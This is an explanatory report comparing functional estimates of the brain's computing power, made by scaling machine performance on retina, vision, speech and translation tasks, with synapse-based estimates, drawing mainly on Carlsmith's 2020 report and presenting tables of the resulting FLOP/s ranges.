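# Do functional and synapse-based estimates of the brain's computing power agree?

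## What the two kinds of estimate measure

Since at least the 1950s, researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computing power, meaning how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. Some, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used these estimates to forecast when machines would catch up with people. Two approaches are common. For a synapse-based estimate, researchers count the signals that pass between brain cells and allow a small amount of arithmetic for each signal. For a functional estimate, they find a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, and scale the computing power the machine uses up to the whole brain. Both approaches often lead to figures between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, but it is not obvious how strongly this agreement suggests that the figures are right.

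*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) discusses both kinds of estimate at length. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A neuron typically receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a long fibre called an axon. The end of the axon splits into branches, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down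 the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The expected size of the push is the synapse's weight, which changes with the history of activity in the two neurons.

A neuron's firing rate is the average number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). A neuron with a rate of 0.5 Hz spikes once every two seconds on average. The first kind of estimate counts spikes through synapses, so a single spike from a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses counts 1,000 times.

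The unit for computers is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second, so a machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for 100 seconds performs 10^16 FLOP. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion.

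The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the top end is 10,000 times as large as the bottom. This gap is wider than the one between the V100 and Fugaku.

The machines in the second kind of estimate are mostly deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after another simple step. Engineers train a network by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs are good. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition, so the FLOP are fairly easy to count.

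### The two methods

A synapse-based estimate is the number of synapses times the average firing rate times the number of FLOP needed to model each spike through a synapse. If a piece of tissue has 1,000 synapses, for example, and each receives one spike every two seconds, the estimate is 500 FLOP/s at one FLOP per spike and 50,000 FLOP/s at 100 FLOP per spike.

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, notes of Carlsmith's conversations with a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, explains why one FLOP might be enough for each spike through a synapse. The spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's weight. A program can imitate this by adding the weight to the voltage, which is one addition. It can leave out all the other chemistry inside the cell, on the argument that a process in a cell can affect what the brain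 does only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells.

A functional estimate starts with the computing power a program needs to do the job of a piece of neural tissue, rather than with synapses, and scales it up to the whole brain. Suppose the tissue holds a thousandth of the brain's neurons and the program needs a million FLOP/s to do its whole job. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^9 FLOP/s for the brain. This multiplier, called the scaling factor, could instead be based on mass, volume, synapse count or energy use, and each would give a different result. Researchers have worked mainly from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and from the visual cortex, the region of the brain that begins to process what the retina sends it.

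Carlsmith calls the two approaches the "mechanistic method" and the "functional method". He credits the names to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose arguments had prompted the investigation, but notes that Amodei's own conception of the mechanistic method is somewhat more specific. Both approaches were in use before they had these names. In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and in 1989 Ralph Merkle tried both approaches.

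"Mechanistic" also covers more than counting synapses. It includes any estimate of the computation needed to model the brain's biological machinery, at whatever level of detail the modeller thinks necessary. Depending on the level of detail, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. Synapse-based estimates are the most common mechanistic kind, and the kind this report compares with functional estimates.

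### Sufficient, minimum and equivalent

Both methods, if they work, yield a sufficient budget, meaning enough FLOP/s for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, so the computer doesn't have to work the way a brain does or be conscious. His examples include taking up to an hour to write code that solves a complex software problem from a description, and taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average peer reviewer. Writing the software may be very hard, and knowing a sufficient budget doesn't show how to do it.

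Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain why knowing that an amount is enough does not reveal the minimum. Someone wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge across the local river. They count the bricks in a bridge that already crosses it and get, say, 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do, because they have studied one example and have not worked out the limits of efficient bridge-building.

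Evolution had to build the brain out of slow and unreliable cells, within limits on volume and energy, and without the chance to start again from scratch. Programmers do not face the same constraints and may find methods that need less computation. However, Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, an estimate based on the brain would be closer to the minimum computing power those tasks require, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

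The FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain has no single correct value until we specify what we mean by equivalent. The same problem arises with an ordinary chip. Carlsmith considers how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way" an old processor, the MOS 6502, does. A programmer could imitate every transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the high-level design. Each approach would take a different number of FLOP/s, and none of them is *the* algorithm of the chip. Carlsmith found no criterion that picks out a single level for the brain either, so he kept to the looser question of how many FLOP/s would be enough.

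### What FLOP/s leave out

A budget in FLOP/s covers only arithmetic. A computer also has to store its numbers and move them to the right place in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. The rate at which it can move them is its bandwidth. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, reported that he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

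Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming that memory and bandwidth are ample, though not absurdly so. His figures therefore don't show which actual computers could match a person. Marblestone pointed out that the brain stores long-term memories in the same place it computes, whereas a conventional computer may need many additional operations to find and update stored data. He thought much of the brain's hardware might be for storage and look-up, which would complicate any estimate that treats memory separately.

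Both methods also leave out the computation needed for training, because they estimate only how fast a finished system would have to run. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself in training. A computer that could run a system as capable as the brain might therefore not be nearly powerful enough to train one.

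### Why agreement would matter

Each method has a step that nobody can yet check. In a synapse-based estimate, that step is deciding how many FLOPs a spike requires. Marblestone thought more than one might well be necessary, since the effect of a spike could depend on recent spikes at the same synapse, on the concentrations of different ions and on which neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons) are present.

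A synapse-based estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same kind of counting to the V100 chip. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so someone who counted its parts without understanding how it works would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000.

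A functional estimate depends on the machine and the brain region doing the same job, not on how much computation a spike is assumed to take. For much of the brain, nobody knows what that job is. Marblestone did not think it obvious that the visual cortex does anything like detecting objects. He thought it might instead predict future inputs and rewards, for example, and he considered every estimate based on comparing the visual system with current deep networks highly uncertain. Neuroscientists understand the retina much better, but the rest of the brain may not be enough like it. The retina probably changes less with experience and has sparser connections than the cortex.

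Because these doubts differ, agreement between the two kinds of estimate could reassure us about the synapse-based one. If synapses do a million times more useful computation than the synapse-based estimates allow for, a machine that fully matched a brain region would probably need a lot of computation too, unless its designers had found a much more efficient way to do the same work. The functional figure would then be well above the synapse-based one. If it isn't, we have less reason to worry that the synapse-based figure is far too low. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) gives the functional figures less weight than the mechanistic ones, and treats the functional figures from the visual cortex as "some weak evidence" that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low.

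The check is lopsided, however, because two estimates of a sufficient amount of computing power can differ by a factor of a thousand and both be correct, just as 100,000 bricks and 100 million bricks are both enough for the bridge. A low functional estimate, if sound, would show that a high synapse-based estimate was larger than necessary, but would not refute it.

Before relying on the match, people need to know whether the two ranges overlap when both are calculated with equal care. They also need to know whether the methods are independent, since an overlap means little if both rest on the same guesses about the brain. Those who forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can, also need to know what the answers imply for their predicted dates.

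## Calculating an estimate from brain regions that machines can match

To make a functional estimate, a researcher chooses a brain region, a task it performs and a machine that performs the same task. The researcher must correct the machine's FLOP/s before scaling them up to the whole brain, because the region may also do other things and the machine may do the task worse than a person.

### The formula

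Together, these steps give:

whole-brain FLOP/s = machine cost × performance correction ÷ (task share × region's share of the brain)

The machine compute is the FLOP/s the machine uses when it works at a human pace. The performance correction is the factor by which this compute must increase for the machine to do the task as well as a person. The task share is the fraction of the region's processing that goes to the task. Dividing by the region's share of the brain is the same as multiplying by the scaling factor.

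As a made-up example, suppose a program tells smells apart using 10^9 FLOP/s but would need five times as much computation to do as well as a person. If the matching brain region holds 2% of the brain's neurons and uses half its processing for this task, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^9 × 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02), or 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

A tenfold error in any of the four numbers changes the result tenfold. The shares are in the denominator, so assuming that the machine does only a small share of the region's work gives a higher figure for the brain. Engineers can measure how much computation a machine uses, and anatomists can count neurons or weigh tissue, but there is no agreed way to measure the task share or the performance correction.

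### Edges and motion in the retina

The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, send about a million fibres down the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, assumed that each fibre reports on one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness either between neighbouring points, which indicates an edge, or between one moment and the next, which indicates motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec also assumed that the retina processes about ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. Multiplying these numbers gives:

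10^6 fibres × 100 calculations per detection × 10 detections per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec counted computer instructions, which are not quite the same as FLOP, but others have treated one instruction as roughly one FLOP. In terms of the formula, he set both the task share and the performance correction to one, which means he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion and that a robot vision program does this equally well.

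Carlsmith points out that the retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, adapt to different levels of light and suppress vision while the eye jumps. Neuroscientists may find more functions. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for the computation used in robot vision to be accurate, so the main doubt is how much of the retina's work they cover.

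The figure also cannot be checked against an artificial retina. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), people with retinal implants are still functionally blind after 30 years of work on the devices. Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, attributed this to how the implants connect to nerve fibres, not to a lack of computing power. The electrodes stimulate many fibres at once, and surgeons cannot tell in advance which ones they will reach. He said people in the field generally agree that a computer could produce usable signals if engineers could connect it to the right fibres one by one.

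### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his 1988 book scaled up from the retina by neuron count and arrived at 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14.

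Anders Sandberg objected to volume because the two tissues have different structures and face different constraints, and he preferred neuron count. Moravec replied that evolution can shrink neurons while keeping the overall cost in energy and materials the same, so a count of neurons may not say much about how much computation a piece of tissue can do. Carlsmith calculated the result for five possible bases:

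| Basis for scaling | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate from Moravec's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |

The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^15, a factor of 1,000, even though every row uses the same figure for the retina's computation. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about the retina itself. Moravec gave its weight as 0.02 grams, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gave 0.4 grams, 20 times as much. The neuron ratio depends on whether the count includes the retina's roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells. The synapse ratio, which leads to the highest estimates, relies on Sarpeshkar's figure of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith did not know where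 that figure came from.

No scaling factor corrects for differences in how much computation the retina and the rest of the brain do per unit of tissue. Moravec thought the retina might do more than the average brain circuit, since vision matters so much to survival, in which case his method would overestimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith was more concerned that the rest of the brain could require additional computation because it can change more with experience than the retina can. Meister did not consider the retina especially simple, since it probably has around 100 cell types and uses almost every known chemical messenger. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less computation than such a simulation, because its designers would choose methods that suit silicon.

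### Predicting the retina's spikes

More recent models of the retina lead to much higher figures. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict the spikes ganglion cells send in response to natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate cells with a two-layer network that carries information from one time step to the next. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could in principle explain.

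The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of this computation is in the first layer, which all the cells share, so predicting more cells adds little computation. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would take 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Multiplying by a million ganglion cells gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina.

Carlsmith was unsure how many cells to assume. A typical experiment involves only 5 to 15, which works out to about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the estimate for the retina based on the same network would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 200 times the earlier one.

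For the primate network, he calculated about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. He assumed that each ganglion cell would need its own network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. Multiplying by the table's scaling factors of 10^3 to 10^6 gives whole-brain estimates of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the salamander network and 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the primate network.

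For the retina alone, these figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. Part of the gap probably exists because the machines have different tasks. A robot vision program has to find edges and movement, using any shortcut that works, while a spike-predicting network has to reproduce the output of individual cells over time, including details that may not affect what the animal sees.

Moravec's figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the combined work of about a thousand neurons. In a discussion on the website Edge, he said that representing each neuron separately would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot", because it rules out optimisations across a whole circuit. But with good models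 of neurons and a wiring diagram, a programmer could simulate the network directly, without having to discover those optimisations.

Moravec's target seems the better one for estimating how much computing power is enough, since the aim is to perform the brain's tasks, not to reproduce its signals. But the estimate is reliable only if the rest of the brain can do without the details he leaves out. The retina researcher E.J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that when a model gets a cell's response slightly wrong, nobody knows whether the error matters.

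The spike-predicting networks may also be larger than necessary. Their designers chose the input size and the number of layers, and have not yet shown that a good prediction requires so much computation. Meister said that much more compact models, in which each neuron is a single point with simple synapses, have worked well at predicting the retina's output. He added that current models explain about 80% of the variation in its response to natural scenes. Carlsmith found it telling that the salamander network would need 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process images of 50 by 50 pixels, while an image classifier can handle much larger colour images using about half as much computation. The classifier plausibly does some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, and a lot that the retina doesn't.

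But the networks don't yet do everything the retina does. Their designers trained them on a narrow set of small black-and-white images, and the networks don't adapt to changes in light. They also predict each cell's activity separately, and a full model might have to capture correlations between cells' activity. Results from salamanders may not apply to people. Adaptation is the least worrying of these gaps for the compute estimate, since Meister thought a model with three variables could capture most of it.

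### Image classification and the visual cortex

Signals from the retina enter the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, mainly at the primary visual cortex, or V1. Later areas of the visual cortex process them further. The machine in the functional estimates is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a label such as "dog" to a picture.

There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex process images in similar ways. Many V1 neurons respond to lines and edges at particular angles, and units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to similar features. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's internal activity to predict spikes in monkey V1. Their model explained 51.6% of the variation that a model could explain, slightly more than the 49.8% for a network trained directly on the monkeys' neural activity. Other researchers have used networks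 to design images that make neurons in V4, a later visual area, fire faster than they do naturally. But a network can predict a neuron's activity without doing everything the neuron does.

Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a classifier whose designers tried to keep its FLOP count low, to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to recognise images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network's five best guesses include the correct label about 95% of the time, compared with 94.9% for one human annotator. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching the human pace would take about 10^10 FLOP/s.

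A 1995 estimate put the number of neurons in human V1 at about 3 × 10^8. Later counts in chimpanzees suggest that this could be up to ten times too low, so Carlsmith used a range of 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^10 FLOP/s by these shares gives 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This simple version assumes that V1 only classifies images and that EfficientNet-B2 does it as well as a person.

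**Task share.** V1 clearly does other work too. It can fill in missing parts of a moving pattern, and its neurons change with experience. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to pictures also carry information about the animal's own movements. More generally, Meister doubted that neuroscientists can assign a separate job to each small piece of the brain, because signals injected into one part turn up in many others.

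The recordings from monkeys give a rough idea of how much of V1's processing goes to the task. In about half of the V1 neurons, the image accounted for about 28% of the variation in spiking on average, and classifiers could explain roughly half of this. Multiplying these shares (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7%, counting the other neurons as zero. However, the share of activity a model can predict isn't necessarily the share of processing that goes to the task. Carlsmith used 1% of V1 as his low value.

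He also doubted that the task share has a true value, and compared estimating it with asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow doesn't do a definite fraction of what legs do, so even a very cautious lower limit, such as a millionth, may be meaningless. A classifier and the visual cortex may be just as hard to compare.

**Performance correction.** EfficientNet-B2 matches a person on ImageNet, but the benchmark covers only 1,000 categories. People can probably recognise more than 10,000, including individual things such as a particular mug. Classifiers can also mislabel an image after tiny changes that may be invisible to a person. When Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors on photographs that showed objects in less typical ways, performance fell by 40 to 45% compared with other benchmarks. In an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues (2018),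 people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Networks beat them by more than five percentage points on unaltered pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones.

Carlsmith considered performance corrections of 10, 100 and 1,000. The retina has about a million output fibres and a typical classifier receives about 150,000 numbers per image, so matching the retina's resolution might take up to ten times as much computation. A correction of 100 is roughly the extra computation that BiT-L needs, a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. He reached 1,000 by multiplying by another ten to allow for further improvements, and did not regard it as an upper limit.

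A task share of 1% and a performance correction of 10 raise the simple V1 figure a thousandfold, to between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. For his final estimates, Carlsmith also considered the whole visual cortex, which he put at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If classification takes up 10% of the visual cortex and the correction is 10, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. With a task share of 1% and a correction of 100, it is 10^15 to 10^16. His highest case uses 1% of V1 alone and a correction of 1,000, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. The full range is 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and most of its width comes from numbers that Carlsmith called "very made-up".

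### The choice of network

The machine's FLOP count depends heavily on which network the researcher chooses. A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, also compares V1 with an image classifier, but it uses CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, about 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Assuming ten images a second, and scaling up from V1's 280 million neurons to the brain's 86 billion, gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The calculation includes no task share or performance correction. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

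Both networks count as roughly human-level at recognising images, so that description alone leaves the required computing power uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000. Image size explains little of the difference, because the 512 by 512 images the post assumes have only about five times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images that classifiers typically receive.

If the aim is to estimate a sufficient amount of compute, the right network is the one that does the job with the least compute, but people disagree about what counts as doing the job. Someone who thinks EfficientNet-B2 falls short could multiply its compute by a performance correction or use a stronger network, though doing both in full would count some of the same improvement twice. Switching to CoAtNet-7 already raises the compute by more than the largest correction Carlsmith tried, and adjusting for the task share would raise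 it further. With a task share of 1%, the forum estimate would rise to 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

After collecting most of the data, the post's author concluded that the comparison's starting assumption, that an existing algorithm already does what the brain region does, does not hold. The eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light, while the network receives about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also pieces together blurred fragments as the eye moves, builds something like a three-dimensional model and follows how a scene changes, although some of this may happen outside V1.

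The choice of task can affect the estimate as much as the choice of network. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in an image, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Locating objects may be closer to what the visual cortex does, but researchers would have to define human-level performance for that task.

The operation count might also be too high, because much of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying by zero or adding zero, which special hardware can skip. The chip maker Cerebras put the wasted share of multiplications at 50 to 98%, so skipping them could cut the count by a factor of 2 to 50.

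### Speech, translation and movement

Eric Drexler (2019) applied the method to other abilities in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He compared several AI systems with the brain and argued that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw computing capacity. For each task, he estimated what fraction of such a machine an AI system would need, and what fraction of the brain's activity an equivalent task would take up. For example, if the system needs a hundred-thousandth of the machine and the task takes up a thousandth of the brain, the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain at 10^13 FLOP/s.

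For image recognition, Drexler assumed that a machine needs 10^10 FLOP/s and guessed that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, as in Carlsmith's middle case. Carlsmith's result is 100 to 1,000 times higher because he applied a performance correction of 100 and gave the visual cortex 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, while Drexler gave it more than 10% of the brain. The visual cortex's share depends on whether it is measured by mass or by neurons, because the cortex accounts for about 80% of the brain's mass but only about 16 billion of its neurons.

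For speech recognition, Drexler used Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes a speaker in real time using about 10^9 FLOP/s. He assumed that the relevant regions make up 1% of the brain and spend 10% of their processing on this task, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For translation, he estimated that a Google system uses 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second and that the equivalent task takes 1% of the brain's total activity, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s. That 1% covers vocabulary, grammar and idiom, but not a broader understanding of what the sentence means.

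Drexler's argument relies more on the pattern across tasks than on any single figure. He wrote that if the brain needed more than 10^15 FLOP/s, each of these seemingly substantial tasks would have to correspond to an implausibly small fraction of the brain's activity. The pattern gives some protection against an error in one task's share of brain activity, but less if he left the same thing out each time, and he applied no performance correction to any of the three AI systems. The forum post's author thought speech recognition still fell short of people, who can follow one voice in a crowded room. A correction of 1,000 for speech would raise Drexler's estimate from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

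Kurzweil also worked from hearing, using software by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds with 10^11 calculations per second. He took this task to involve about 0.1% of the brain, which gave 10^14 for the whole brain. His estimate from the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, was 10^15. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he put the requirement for simulating the function of all brain regions at about 10^16 calculations per second, ten times his cerebellum estimate.

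The table lists the whole-brain estimates, with calculations per second treated as FLOP/s. The retina ranges use Carlsmith's scaling factors.

| Task or region | Machine or model | Machine cost (FLOP/s) | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and motion | Moravec, robot vision | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, predicting spikes | Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
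| Retina, predicting spikes | Batty and colleagues | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, classifying images | Carlsmith, EfficientNet-B2 | 10^10 | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| V1, classifying images | Forum post, CoAtNet-7 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Visual cortex, recognising images | Drexler, image network | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Speech recognition | Drexler, Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Translation | Drexler, Google's system | 10^11 | 10^13 |
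| Locating sounds | Kurzweil, Watts's software | 10^11 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | Kurzweil | not listed | 10^15 |

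## Checking whether the two ranges overlap

The functional estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, so whether they agree with the synapse-based range depends partly on which functional estimates researchers choose. Carlsmith gets a synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse.

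The figures also don't all count the same thing. Some are in units other than FLOP/s, and some include operations that others leave out.

### Instructions, bits and FLOP

Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Kurzweil counted calculations, and Merkle counted synaptic operations. Carlsmith lists such figures together but did not investigate how their units compare with FLOP/s. A twofold or threefold difference between a figure in instructions per second and one in FLOP/s may therefore come only from the units.

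Converting bits to operations can cause larger errors. Carlsmith quotes Robert Freitas (1996), who multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second, and treated the result as 10^14 bits per second. Freitas then divided by 64, because large supercomputers handled numbers 64 bits long, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom (1998) allowed 5 bits for each signal but counted every bit as an operation, which gave about 10^17 operations per second. Freitas's conversion would have reduced Bostrom's total to about 4 × 10^15, while Bostrom's would have left Freitas's total at 10^14. The choice of conversion can change an estimate by a factor of 64, and neither conversion measures how much arithmetic a program needs when a spike arrives.

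AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, converts from a unit that is even further from arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a network. The group estimated the brain's performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The supercomputers it compared performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP per traversed edge. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, most of which lies inside the synapse-based range. The synapse-based range is so wide that the whole estimate would also fit inside it at one FLOP per edge. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain's ratio is likely to resemble a supercomputer's.

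Even when two estimates are both in FLOP, researchers may have counted operations differently. Some count a neural network's multiplication and addition for each input as two FLOP, while others count them as one "multiply-accumulate", so confusing these units causes an error of a factor of two.

FLOP also vary in precision, the number of bits used for each number. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8 would be enough for a spike through a synapse, because synapses don't seem to store their weights very finely. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated at least 4.7 bits per synapse, and Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) cite experiments in which some synapses had as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. By a rough count of bits, a 32-bit operation is worth four 8-bit operations. That factor of four is much smaller than the orders of magnitude that separate the estimates.

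### Silent synapses and multiplications by zero

A much larger difference comes from counting operations that don't change anything. A synapse-based estimate counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting only spikes, also at one FLOP each, gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Including updates without spikes therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

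FLOP counts for neural networks usually include multiplications by zero, which are the equivalent of silent synapses. Counting them could make a functional estimate 2 to 50 times too high, by Cerebras's figures. Leaving them out wouldn't change Moravec's figure, because it comes from conventional robot vision programs.

When estimating a sufficient budget, it makes sense to leave out wasted operations on both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith considered them an engineering problem, not a basic feature of what the brain does. But a program can skip a silent synapse only if nothing important happens there between spikes. For example, the program may have to track changes in the synapse's weight during that time.

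The same choice comes up with neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a classic set of equations for how ion flow changes a neuron's voltage. Updating it every 0.1 milliseconds takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Sarpeshkar (2010) appears to budget for the model only when a neuron spikes, at 1,200 FLOP per spike. At his average firing rate of 5 Hz, the total is 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly 200 times less for the same equations.

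### The ranges side by side

The table compares the functional ranges with the synapse-based one on a logarithmic scale, using the figures as their authors counted them.

| Functional estimate | Range (FLOP/s) | Width in orders of magnitude | Part inside 10^13 to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^12 to 10^15 | 3 | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Retina, salamander spike network | 10^16 to 10^19 | 3 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
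| Retina, primate spike network | 10^17 to 10^20 | 3 | only the point 10^17 |
| V1, before corrections | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 | 1 | none |
| Visual cortex, after corrections | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 4.5 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

The estimates from Moravec's retina figure cover the lower half of the synapse-based range and extend one order of magnitude below it. Scaling by synapse count gives estimates well inside the range, while scaling by neuron count gives estimates at its bottom edge and scaling by energy use gives estimates below it.

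The estimates from networks that predict retinal spikes hardly overlap with the synapse-based range. They don't overlap with the estimates from Moravec's figure either, even though all three sets start from the retina. The lowest estimate from the salamander network is ten times the highest from Moravec's figure. Whether the functional method agrees with the synapse-based one therefore depends on which retina model one trusts.

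The visual cortex estimates cover the entire synapse-based range, but only after Carlsmith's corrections for task share and performance. Together, these corrections multiply the simple estimate by 100 in his lowest case, 10,000 in the middle case and 100,000 in the highest. Without them, the V1 estimate is too low to overlap. Any combined correction between about 30 and 30,000 would put the whole V1 estimate inside the range, so we can't use the match to tell whether the right correction is closer to 50 or to 20,000. The match depends more on Carlsmith's guesses about these corrections than on the measured amount of computation needed to run the network.

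Several other functional estimates are single numbers. Kurzweil's two figures and the one from the forum post fall inside the range. Drexler's figures for translation and image recognition are at the bottom of the range, and his figure for speech recognition is ten times lower.

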